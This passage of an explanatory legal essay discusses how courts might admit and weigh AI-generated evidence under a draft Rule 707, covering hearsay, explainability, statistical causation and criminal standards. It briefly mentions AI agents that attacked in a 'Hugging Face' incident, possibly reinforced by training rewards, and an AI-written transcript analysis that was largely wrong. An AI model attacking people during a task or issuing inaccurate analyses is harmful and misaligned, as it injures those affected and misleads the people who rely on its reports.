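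Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless an exception applies. The committee had rejected hearsay as a model because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would close the gap quickly, but under the committee's draft courts would ask better questions, such as whether an independent party has tested the system, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output.

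The rule would also matter to investigations of AI harm. A plain log of an agent's commands contains no opinion, so it should fall outside the rule. An AI-written analysis of 1,300 transcripts, like the one in the Hugging Face inquiry, contains many conclusions that a court would normally want from an expert. Since much of that analysis was wrong, a court should not admit something similar just because an employee printed it out.

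### When does it matter why the model did it?

Under the draft note to Rule 707, a court should usually exclude an AI result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result can overcome this if an expert establishes the system's reliability by describing how it was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

Courts can decide most claims for harm without tracing a calculation through a neural network. They have decided drug cases using clinical trials and population studies when nobody fully understood how the drug worked. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury could consider Autopilot's design, Tesla's warnings and its record of the driver's 23 lockouts. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. Derek Mobley can try to prove his case against Workday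 by comparing how often its software rejects older and younger applicants.

Statistical comparison can fail an individual, however, even when it proves that a system does harm. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 emergency patients suffer a dangerous delay in hospitals that use a triage score, and 10 of every 1,000 do in otherwise identical hospitals that don't. If the score prevents no delays, the chance that it caused a particular patient's delay is

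(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33%

Civil courts in the US generally require a patient to show a probability of more than 50% that the score harmed them. All 15 patients could lose, although the score harmed five of them, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being among the five. In such a case, it matters a great deal why the system gave a particular patient a low priority.

The court still may not need to look inside the model. An expert could apply the other hospitals' triage method to each patient's record and see who would have been treated in time. For the insulin device, rerunning the software with one reading changed could show whether a faulty sensor caused the wrong dose. Such tests show whether the harm would have happened otherwise, which is the legal question of causation. If the model version or the record of its inputs is gone, some courts can compensate a patient for the lost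 chance of a better outcome, which in this example might mean a third of her loss.

The model's internals and training matter more when the dispute is about the developer's conduct. A victim of the Hugging Face attack might claim that OpenAI had carelessly rewarded its agents for similar behaviour. A rerun could show that the agents tend to attack, but the court would need training records, and perhaps experiments on the model, to find out whether training caused that tendency.

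Criminal courts should be stricter than civil courts when an AI result is the main evidence against someone, because the defendant may go to prison and not just lose money. If the prosecution can neither explain the result nor show from independent tests how often the system is wrong in similar cases, the court should exclude the result. That rule would have required the Post Office to produce Horizon's error records before asking a jury to trust the system's figures.
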